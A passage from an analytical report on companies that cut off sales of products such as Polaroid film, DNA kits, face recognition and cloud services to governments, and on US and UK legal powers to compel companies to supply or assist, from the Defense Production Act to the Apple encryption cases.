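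Polaroid then sent four men to South Africa to look at how Frank & Hirsch treated its workers and who used the products. They returned with a plan the company called the Polaroid Experiment. Polaroid would keep selling to private customers, refuse to sell to the government, and spend a year improving pay and conditions for the distributor's Black employees. It explained the plan in full-page advertisements in major newspapers and 20 Black weeklies. Hunter went to the United Nations in 1971 to argue for the boycott, and Polaroid fired her. Williams had already left. Jovonna Jones writes in the Boston Art Review that he said managers had threatened his job if he did not keep quiet, while the company said he had resigned.

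The ban on government sales lasted seven years, but the distributor, Frank & Hirsch, ignored it for at least part of that time. In November 1977 the Boston Globe reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Frank & Hirsch was selling Polaroid film to the government for passbooks. On 21 November Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa. UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*, an archive's description of a contemporary radio programme, calls Polaroid the first major American firm to withdraw for political reasons. Polaroid's management denied knowing that the distributor was breaking the agreement.

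That denial may have been honest, but the workers had already called the ban a ruse in 1971 because Polaroid was still supplying Frank & Hirsch. Polaroid had the same problem as drug makers that relied on their wholesalers' promises, because it had given the distributor a rule but had assigned nobody outside the distributor to check that it was followed.

South Africa probably lost little when the supply of film stopped. It had been putting photographs in passbooks since the 1950s, before the ID-2 existed, and it kept the pass laws until 1986. The campaign had more effect on other companies, several of which began to question their own presence in South Africa. The experiment also helped to inspire the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code under which American firms promised to treat their South African workers as they would treat Americans.

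### Thermo Fisher's DNA kits in Xinjiang and Tibet

Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts biotechnology company, sells equipment that turns a blood or saliva sample into a genetic profile, which police can store and compare with others. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang, home to China's mostly Muslim Uyghur minority, were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65. The company decided in February 2019 to stop selling the equipment there, according to *Biotech Giant Thermo Fisher Stops Selling DNA Sequencers in Repressive Chinese Region* (Meyer, 2019). Human Rights Watch, the Belgian geneticist Yves Moreau and members of the US Congress had been pressing it.

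Police in Xinjiang kept getting the equipment. In June 2021 the New York Times reported, based on Chinese procurement records, that local companies were buying Thermo Fisher products and reselling them to the region's police. The US government had already put those police on its export blacklist, so the resales got around American law as well as the company's own rule. Thermo Fisher replied that its authorised distributors had agreed not to make such sales, and that the buyers in the records were not in its system. If so, the products had been resold at least once after leaving its control.

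The second halt was to sales of DNA collection kits in Tibet. In 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated that police there had taken DNA from between a quarter and a third of the population. According to International Campaign for Tibet's *US company halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibetan region*, the findings showed that police were collecting from whole communities rather than from suspects. Human Rights Watch found that police had taken DNA from children as young as five without their parents' consent.

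Thermo Fisher at first defended its Chinese contracts. Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher will no longer sell DNA kits in Tibet* quotes its claim that the contracts were meant "to match only the needs of routine police casework and forensic investigations". The company couldn't see how police used the kits, but because the claim was about quantity, it could compare the number of kits in an order with the number of crimes a police force was likely to investigate. This works only for orders the company sees, and a reseller that supplies many police forces can hide a large order among ordinary ones.

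In January 2024, Axios' *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet* (2024) reported that the company had stopped selling the kits in the region. Thermo Fisher said it had decided to stop in mid-2023 "based on a number of factors", which it did not name, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). By the company's account, Tibetan groups had campaigned for months against sales that had already ended. A US congressional commission had also asked in October 2023 for limits on exports of DNA kits to China. Students for a Free Tibet credited "the power of our collective organizing", while other groups asked for more transparency, according to Radio Free Asia's *US biotech firm halts sales of DNA collection kits in Tibet* (2024). Their request was reasonable, because when a seller announces neither its sales nor its refusal, outsiders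 can check only Chinese procurement notices.

Both halts followed administrative borders. Wang and Moreau (2024), in *US Company Must Stop Supplying China's Regime DNA Surveillance Tech*, argued that Thermo Fisher was still supplying Chinese police. They illustrated the article with a photograph of officers taking samples in Yushu, a Tibetan district of Qinghai province, outside the Tibet Autonomous Region where the company had stopped selling. Police in Qinghai could buy the same kits for the same purpose without breaking any company rule. Chinese firms also make forensic DNA kits, so even a nationwide halt would probably have slowed the collection more than it reduced it, but it would have denied the police what may be a better product and ended the company's part in the programme.

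### Face recognition in June 2020

Three American companies stepped back from police face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The pressure on them began before the protests. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon employees asked the company that year to scale the project back, and in 2019 Axon, which makes police body cameras, ruled out face matching on the advice of its ethics board.

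The promises differed a good deal.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering "general purpose" face recognition | No end date | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon | To bar police from using Rekognition | One year | Extended the ban in 2021 "until further notice" |
| Microsoft | Not to sell to US police departments | Until a national law governs the technology | Congress has passed no such law |

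IBM's promise, on 8 June 2020, was the only one that covered all customers, but it applied only to "general purpose" face recognition. IBM also said it opposed using the technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling" and violations of basic rights, as quoted in EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of* noted that IBM's face recognition business was already minimal, and that it still seemed to be selling police software for predicting crime. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, with face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its commitment because it had built the system for one customer's specific purpose. That is defensible on the 2020 wording, though probably few readers of the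 announcement expected it.

Amazon's only stated reason for its pause, which began on 10 June, was that it wanted Congress to regulate the technology. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Back Away From Facial Recognition Amid Bias Concerns* reported that groups looking for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using Rekognition. The ban was due to lapse in June 2021, but Amazon extended it indefinitely that May, according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. Amazon's service terms have since described the ban more narrowly, as covering police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. When the US Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon said the ban still held and noted that the service can analyse images in many ways without comparing faces.

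The narrower wording covers police departments but not armies. In November 2026 Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* summarized a Guardian investigation, which found that the Israeli military had used Amazon's face recognition to monitor Palestinians and had told Amazon it was doing so. If that is right, Amazon knew of a use similar to the one that worried its critics in 2020, but its promise did not cover that use.

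By its own account, Microsoft was not selling face recognition to American police departments when it made its announcement, so its business did not change. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) quoted its president, Brad Smith, as saying that the national law it was waiting for had to be "grounded in human rights". The promise did not cover federal agencies or foreign police. A week later the ACLU published emails in which Microsoft had tried to interest the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in the technology a few years before. The promise has still been the most durable of the three, because Congress has not passed such a law in six years and Microsoft has never had to decide whether to renew it. In 2024 Microsoft went further and forbade American police departments to use the OpenAI models on its cloud for face recognition.

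None of the three companies had a reliable way of knowing who was using its face recognition. In an interview broadcast early in 2020, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, said he didn't think the company knew how many police departments used the service. Customers open an account and choose services, and Amazon sees what it bills them for. Police could also buy face recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which were already selling it and had not promised to withhold it from police. Amazon's ban affected only its few police customers.

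### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute over Israel was much larger, because an Israeli intelligence unit had moved a central part of its work onto the company's computers. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area with extra security in Azure, the company's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call on 6 August 2025, reported that the unit used it to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Until then the unit had kept only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, on its own servers. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive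 to plan air strikes in Gaza. Other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

Microsoft had already looked for such uses after earlier reports by the Associated Press and others about the Israeli military's use of Azure. It interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. In the same statement, Microsoft (2025) admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

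The calls were in Microsoft's own data centres, mostly in the Netherlands, and why the company did not know about them is disputed. Its rules bar it from opening customers' files, but its engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and some had served in it. One intelligence source told +972 that Microsoft's Israeli staff were not supposed to know exactly what the material was, but that anyone who heard about audio files and full servers could guess. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the human rights institute IHRB, raises the possibility that the first review cleared the company partly because the staff in Israel who knew most concealed information from it.

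The volume of data was also a clue to mass surveillance that anyone at headquarters could have noticed without opening a file. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the reporters converted to about 200 million hours of audio. The Guardian's sources put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same rate, that would be about 140 million hours, or roughly 25 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank, including infants. The figures are rough, and some of the data may not have been audio, but calls from only a watch list of suspects would not take up that much space.

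Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review on 15 August. The reviewers examined the company's financial records, emails and internal documents, but not the customer's data. On 25 September Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He cited Microsoft's standard terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry had accepted that clause as part of the standard terms, without negotiation, much as the Pentagon does when it buys commercial software.

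Microsoft disabled certain of the ministry's subscriptions to cloud storage and AI services. It told the ministry first and gave it a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. It continued to provide other software, cloud and translation services, and help against cyberattacks.

In July, sixty investors had asked for a review of Microsoft's safeguards, though their shares, worth $80 million, were a small fraction of a company worth more than $3 trillion. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had interrupted Nadella's speeches and camped at the headquarters in Redmond. Like Polaroid, Microsoft dismissed some of the protesters and then did part of what they asked. Insiders also contributed to the reporting, although IHRB credits outside journalism and legal review rather than staff or whistle-blowers. The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents,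 and the reporters' 11 sources included people from the company. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

European law was also a concern. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry had warned that companies storing the data abroad might face human rights lawsuits, and that foreign courts might order them to restrict their services. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway.

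### Where the calls went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's cut-off, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military would comment to the Guardian, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the data reached Amazon. Lawfare saw the episode as an example of a new kind of "kill switch" that companies can use to limit state surveillance, but in this case the article gave the unit time to copy its files before the cut-off.

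Israel moved business away from Microsoft without openly punishing the company. In May 2026 The Jerusalem Post cited estimates that the defence ministry's computing units had moved much of their cloud work in recent months to Amazon and Google, whose employees had pushed it out of the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018. The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale, mostly with ordinary desktop software.

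Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after the inquiry into its work for the ministry, and Microsoft placed the Israeli office under its French one, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The following month, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft said it would strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts, review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries, and let staff report concerns anonymously. The review of clearances is probably the most important of these, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may be legally unable to tell managers in Redmond what a customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* noted that Microsoft's summary left out the departures in Israel,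 and that the investigators had never examined the data itself.

In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reported that the cut-off was complicating the US government's prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him. The campaigners in Redmond think the partial cut-off is too little. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that in August 2026, a year after their encampment, they were still calling on Microsoft to end all its ties with the Israeli military.

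## Can a government force a company to supply or to help?

Polaroid, Amazon and Microsoft could stop serving an army or a police force because no law obliged them to continue. Where a government has such a law, the company can comply, go to court or close the service. In the United States, the Defense Production Act covers goods and services for national defence, and the All Writs Act covers help in carrying out court orders. Surveillance statutes cover the records and messages that telephone and internet companies hold. Companies have usually lost when a statute plainly covered the demand. Governments have found it harder to enforce orders to make something new, especially software that would weaken the company's security.

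### Taking over the plant

When the country was at war or close to it, Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916 required manufacturers to accept military orders, fill them ahead of other work and sell at a price the secretary of war thought reasonable. If an owner refused, the president could seize the plant, and the owner risked up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

In 1918 Smith & Wesson was making revolvers for the Army in Springfield, Massachusetts, and requiring its employees to sign individual contracts promising not to join a union. The National War Labor Board, which settled disputes in war industries, told the company to drop those contracts and bargain collectively with its workers. Smith & Wesson was willing to keep making revolvers but rejected the ruling, and in September the War Department took over the plant and ran it until after the armistice.

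Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer with shops and a mail-order business, lost control of its premises in a similar dispute. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied orders from the wartime labour board to extend a union contract. President Roosevelt ordered a seizure, and on 27 April 1944 two soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the business in May, but the Army seized stores and warehouses in seven cities that December. Roosevelt relied on a law covering plants equipped to produce things the war effort might need. A trial judge ruled in January 1945 that selling goods did not count as producing them. An appeals court reversed that decision in June, but the Army left in October, and the Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the law allowed a president to seize shops.

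When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act both allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. Its lawyers called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They argued instead that the president's general powers as chief executive and commander in chief were enough.

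The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. He noted that in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. The owners got their mills back, and a 53-day strike followed.

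A president who wants to seize a plant therefore needs a statute. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The clause in the Selective Service Act is still in force, and it lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a manufacturer that refuses to supply them.

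### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act's main instrument today is the priority order, which leaves the owner in control of the factory but changes which customer's order it fills first. The statute lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of defence contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them, as quoted in the government's Supreme Court brief on Agent Orange (Days, Hunger and colleagues, *Brief for the United States*). Commerce Department regulations set out the procedure.

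1. An agency with delegated authority, most often the Department of War, attaches a priority rating to a contract. The ordinary rating is DO. The higher rating, DX, is for a few programmes of the greatest urgency.
2. The agency sends the order with the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules.
3. The supplier replies in writing, normally within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must accept unless one of the exceptions applies.
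4. If necessary the supplier rearranges its production. DX orders displace DO orders, which displace everything else.
5. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so that a firm making screws must also put the defence order first.

A person who wilfully disobeys the Defense Production Act can get up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. Few cases reach that point. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them with companies that wanted the work anyway.

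Under the Defense Production Act, a supplier must reject a priority order that it can't fill by the delivery date, and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may reject an order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. It may not charge the government more than it would for comparable orders, or impose different terms. The material in an ordinary priority order does not have to be scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists that test as a condition, but in the text of the Defense Production Act it limits only the control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market.

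These rules were written for steel and engines, and they fit a seller's use restrictions awkwardly. A company that forbids every customer to use its product for a certain purpose can argue that the ban is one of its regular terms, which the Act does not override. The government can reply that a buyer who must accept the seller's limits on defence work has not obtained priority for defence. The wording on regular terms seems to favour the company, though less so if it has relaxed those terms for other customers. No court has decided the point, which is partly why nobody could be sure what the threat to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026 would have achieved.

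### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress did not renew it by the 30 September 2025 deadline, and the power to issue new priority orders lapsed for about six weeks. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not sign new rated contracts during the gap, but could arguably still place rated orders under contracts they had already awarded.

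In November 2025 Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence law passed in December extended it to 30 September 2026. The stopgap budget that the president signed in early September 2026 gave it a third short extension. That budget passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The draft of the extension, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, when the stopgap funding also runs out.

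Some provisions don't expire. Among them is section 707, which protects companies that obey an order under the Act.

Congress is also considering a longer renewal, to 2031, that would narrow the president's powers. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026. It would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under the current Act, the president can issue a priority order whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The bill would make a president name an emergency before using the Act against a company that refused. This might matter less than it appears to, since presidents declare national emergencies often and some stay in force for decades.

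### Agent Orange and the cost of obeying

Between 1964 and 1968 the US government bought Agent Orange from several chemical companies through fixed-price contracts under the Defense Production Act. American forces sprayed the herbicide in Vietnam to strip the enemy's cover and destroy its crops. The military set the formula and told the makers to identify the contents only with a three-inch orange band on each drum. Some batches contained dioxin, a toxic by-product.

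Vietnam veterans began suing nine manufacturers in the late 1970s, blaming dioxin for a range of illnesses. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the companies agreed to pay $180 million. Hercules paid $18.8 million and the much smaller Thompson company paid $3.1 million. Together, the two companies had also spent more than $9 million on lawyers, and they then asked the government to reimburse them.

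Their lawyer, Carter Phillips, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the companies were "compelled under the threat of civil and criminal penalties" to make the herbicide, according to the argument transcript in *Hercules, Incorporated v. United States*. Thompson also said the government had to some extent seized its processing facilities. The companies alleged that at least one maker had explicitly objected and that officials had known more about the dangers than they disclosed. The case ended before trial, so the Court assumed these claims were true without proof.

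The companies lost *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to two. The contracts did not promise to cover the makers' legal costs, so the companies had to show that both sides had understood such a promise to exist. Chief Justice William Rehnquist found that unlikely, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and other statutes set out detailed procedures for promising contractors this protection. He accepted that the government, by supplying specifications, had implied that a company could make the product by following them, but he held that this implied promise did not extend to lawsuits by people the product had harmed.

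Thompson also relied on section 707, under which nobody is liable for damages resulting from compliance with an order under the Act. Rehnquist answered that the section gave "immunity, not indemnity". A company could use it as a defence against a lawsuit, but the government did not have to repay a company that paid anyway. He also found the fairness argument weak, since the veterans could not recover from the government either.

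Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented. A company that can refuse a risky order can also demand a higher price for it, and Breyer thought it plausible that the parties to a compulsory order had left the government responsible for risks that only it understood. He wanted the lower courts to examine the facts. In their brief, the government's lawyers disputed that only the government had understood the risks. They wrote that the larger makers knew a good deal about dioxin, and that Hercules had changed its process to eliminate it after a meeting that Dow called in 1966 and that nobody told the government about.

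Breyer had the better argument about bargaining power, at least for Thompson, but the outcome was less harsh than it looks. About 300 veterans refused the settlement, sued on their own and lost. The courts found too little evidence that Agent Orange had caused the illnesses, and held that a contractor who followed government specifications was not liable. In 1988 the Supreme Court adopted that rule nationwide, provided the contractor had warned the government of any hazard that only the contractor knew about. A company that obeys a compulsory order today therefore has a good defence against lawsuits from people its product injures, but if it settles, it has little hope of recovering what it pays.

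### Qwest and the companies that said yes

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American telephone companies for their customers' calling records without a court order. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the largest companies had agreed and that Qwest, which served 14 western states, had refused. Two of the companies it named, Verizon and BellSouth, disputed the report.

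Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, explained the refusal through his lawyer. He had asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal process, and learned that it had none and did not want to use the special court that oversees intelligence surveillance. He concluded that handing over the records would break the privacy rules in telecommunications law, and Qwest kept refusing until he left in June 2002.

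Nacchio later claimed that the refusal had cost Qwest money. He was then defending himself against insider trading charges, accused of selling shares in 2001 while knowing that Qwest was likely to miss its revenue targets. In court papers released in October 2007, he said that the NSA had made an improper request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, and had then denied Qwest secret contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He argued that he had been honestly optimistic about the company because he expected those contracts.

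His claim may be true, but it is unproved. As a defendant, he had a strong motive to make it, and the public evidence comes mostly from his own side. Nobody tested the claim in open court because the courts kept most of the classified material from the jury, which convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007.

The companies that had reportedly agreed faced dozens of lawsuits from customers. In July 2006 AT&T failed to get the leading one dismissed. Two years later Congress ended the litigation by amending the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The FISA Amendments Act required a court to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified one of several facts. One was that the president had authorized the programme between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 to prevent terrorist attacks, and that officials had told the company in writing that it was lawful. Another was that the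 company had given no help at all. The certificate could therefore protect a company without revealing whether it had taken part.

A federal judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, an appeals court upheld the law in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Nacchio's legal judgment had been reasonable in 2001, when a company that handed over records without legal process risked heavy damages. After 2008, a company's lawyers had to consider that Congress might remove that risk retroactively, which made refusal harder to justify to shareholders.

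### Yahoo's secret challenge

The Protect America Act, passed in August 2007, let the US government order internet companies to help with surveillance in cases where it previously had to ask. Officials could direct a provider to help monitor people they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo received its first directives that November and refused to comply. It argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

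The court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay complying until the appeal was decided. The government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. Yahoo gave in on 12 May. In August the appeals court held that the government did not need an ordinary warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance aimed at people believed to be outside the country, and that the safeguards were reasonable.

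The appeals court published its ruling in January 2009 with the name of the challenger, Yahoo, blacked out, and the company could not tell its users that it had fought. While its role was secret, Yahoo got no public credit for resisting and could not rally customers or other companies to its side, as the drug makers had been able to do. Its name came out in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the surveillance programmes. The government released about 1,500 pages of the case file in September 2014.

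### Lavabit closes

Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, went further than Yahoo. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record the details of one user's messages, such as sender, recipient and time. The court sealed the user's name, but a later redaction error confirmed that it was Snowden. Because Lavabit's traffic was encrypted, the FBI's device could not read even those details, so the government demanded the private keys that protected every customer's connections.

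Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data on the one account himself for $3,500, but prosecutors wanted it in real time and would not rely on him to supply it. After a judge ordered him to hand over the keys, he printed them on eleven pages in four-point type, which the FBI called illegible. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy, which he did two days later. The next day, 8 August, he shut the service down, so the FBI could not use the keys to collect new data.

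Levison appealed, arguing that no statute let the government demand keys that would expose all his customers in order to watch one. In April 2014 the appeals court upheld the penalty without deciding that question, because he had not raised the argument properly in the lower court. He had appeared at an early hearing without a lawyer. The government won the case but lost its source of information, because Levison had closed his business. Yahoo, with its shareholders and hundreds of millions of users, was never likely to do the same.

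### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before the police shot them dead. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that the county had issued to Farook for work. The county agreed to a search and the FBI had a warrant, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone could be set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple under the All Writs Act to supply software that would stop the phone from erasing its data, let the FBI enter guesses electronically, and remove the delays that the phone's software added between guesses. Without these protections, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, because the phone's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check each guess. Under the order, the software should work only on this phone, Apple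 could keep it on its own premises, and the government would pay a reasonable cost.

Both sides relied on *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, a 1977 Supreme Court ruling. The Court had upheld an order under the same Act making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspected gamblers dialled. It considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order burdened it, and whether the investigators needed its help. The company's equipment was carrying the suspects' calls, the work was minor and paid for, and the FBI had no other way to record the numbers.

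The government argued that Apple was at least as closely connected, because it had designed the phone, still controlled what software would run on it, and had engineered the protections that blocked a lawful search. Prosecutors also argued that writing code was Apple's ordinary business and that helping with one phone would be a small burden for a company of its size. They described the refusal as a marketing strategy.

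Apple estimated that six to ten engineers would need two to four weeks to build the software. Its main objection was that prosecutors across the country had other phones waiting, and every new order would make the tool more likely to leak. Apple also argued that Congress had already considered the matter in a 1994 wiretapping law, which requires telephone carriers to make their networks tappable but does not let officials dictate a product's design and exempts internet services. Finally, Apple argued that computer code is a form of speech, so forcing the company to write and sign software it thought dangerous would violate the First Amendment.

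On 29 February, while the California case was pending, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York refused to order Apple to extract data from a drug dealer's iPhone 5s. The phone ran older software, so Apple could do this without writing anything new, and it had done so for investigators about 70 times before. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act lets courts fill gaps in procedure but does not give them a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. He also found that Apple was too remote from the crime and that the burden on it was too great. If Orenstein was right, Pym's order in California was clearly wrong, because it asked much more of Apple.

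Neither case reached an appeals court. On 21 March, a day before the hearing in California, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. In New York somebody supplied the passcode, and the government withdrew its appeal in April.

The workaround weakened the government's argument that it needed Apple. In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI's phone specialists had not properly consulted their outside contractors until shortly before the department went to court. One contractor was already about 90 per cent of the way to a solution. The inspector general found no evidence that FBI officials had knowingly misled the court, but some had seemed disappointed to lose a case that might have set a precedent.

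### Britain's notice to Apple

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a communications company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the means of helping with surveillance. The notice can cover the removal of encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice. The company may ask for a review but may not reveal that the notice exists.

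In January 2025 the Home Office served a notice on Apple concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups on the user's devices, so that Apple cannot read the backups even with a warrant. The notice covered data worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The press reported the notice in February, and later that month Apple withdrew the feature from British users and repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would.

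Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The British government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The US government took Apple's side because the notice affected Americans. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had served a second notice in September. Unlike the first, it reportedly applied only to British users, according to EFF (2025), a digital rights group.

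Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. That September, three judges heard the preliminary argument over whether the government could keep refusing to confirm or deny that a notice existed (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They held part of the hearing in public, part without the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, and part without the groups or Apple. Just before the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

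On 19 November the tribunal stated publicly that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) summarizes the ruling as saying that confirming this would tell Britain's adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere. The government's spokesperson then said that the notice simply required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Both sides are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

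The Home Office has so far got roughly what it wanted for users in Britain, but Apple has prevailed elsewhere. Martin observes that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature in Britain. Once a British customer's backups lose this protection, Apple holds the keys and can answer a warrant. Customers elsewhere kept the feature, and Apple avoided building a way around it. That outcome owed much to pressure from Washington, which few other companies could count on.

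### What the courts have not decided

No U.S. appeals court has publicly ruled on whether the government can force a company to remove its own safeguards. Pym and Orenstein were both magistrates, whose decisions bind no other judge. Other rulings may be secret. In 2018 Reuters reported that a federal judge in Fresno, California, had declined to hold Facebook in contempt for refusing to help investigators listen to encrypted Messenger calls, and the courts kept the reasoning sealed. Two senators drafted a bill in 2016 that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it, but it never came to a vote. Courts also have not settled whether an order to write software violates the First Amendment, or resolved Levison's argument about keys that protect every customer.

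The Defense Production Act raises the same problem. A company can reject a rated order for something it does not supply. If a government ordered a standard product without its safety features, the two sides would disagree about whether the company already supplied it. The answer might depend on how much work the change needed. Removing a setting is closer to ordinary supply than weeks of engineering, and the emphasis on burden in *New York Telephone* supports this distinction, although that case concerned a different law. It is also unclear whose claims section 707 protects a company against. In *Hercules* the government argued that it covers only claims by customers whose orders were delayed, but the Court did not decide the question.

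No court has said whether a company may escape an order by closing. After a prosecutor suggested to his lawyer that shutting Lavabit down might breach the court's order, Levison said in August 2013 that he could be arrested for the shutdown, but nobody charged him.

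## How long do technology companies' own rules on military use last?

A government seldom needs a court to remove a technology company's limits on military use, because the company can remove them itself. Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025, about six years and eight months later. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed its ban on military use in January 2024, less than eleven months after combining its rules into a single usage policy. Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, ruled out face recognition on its cameras in 2019 and began a trial of it in December 2025.

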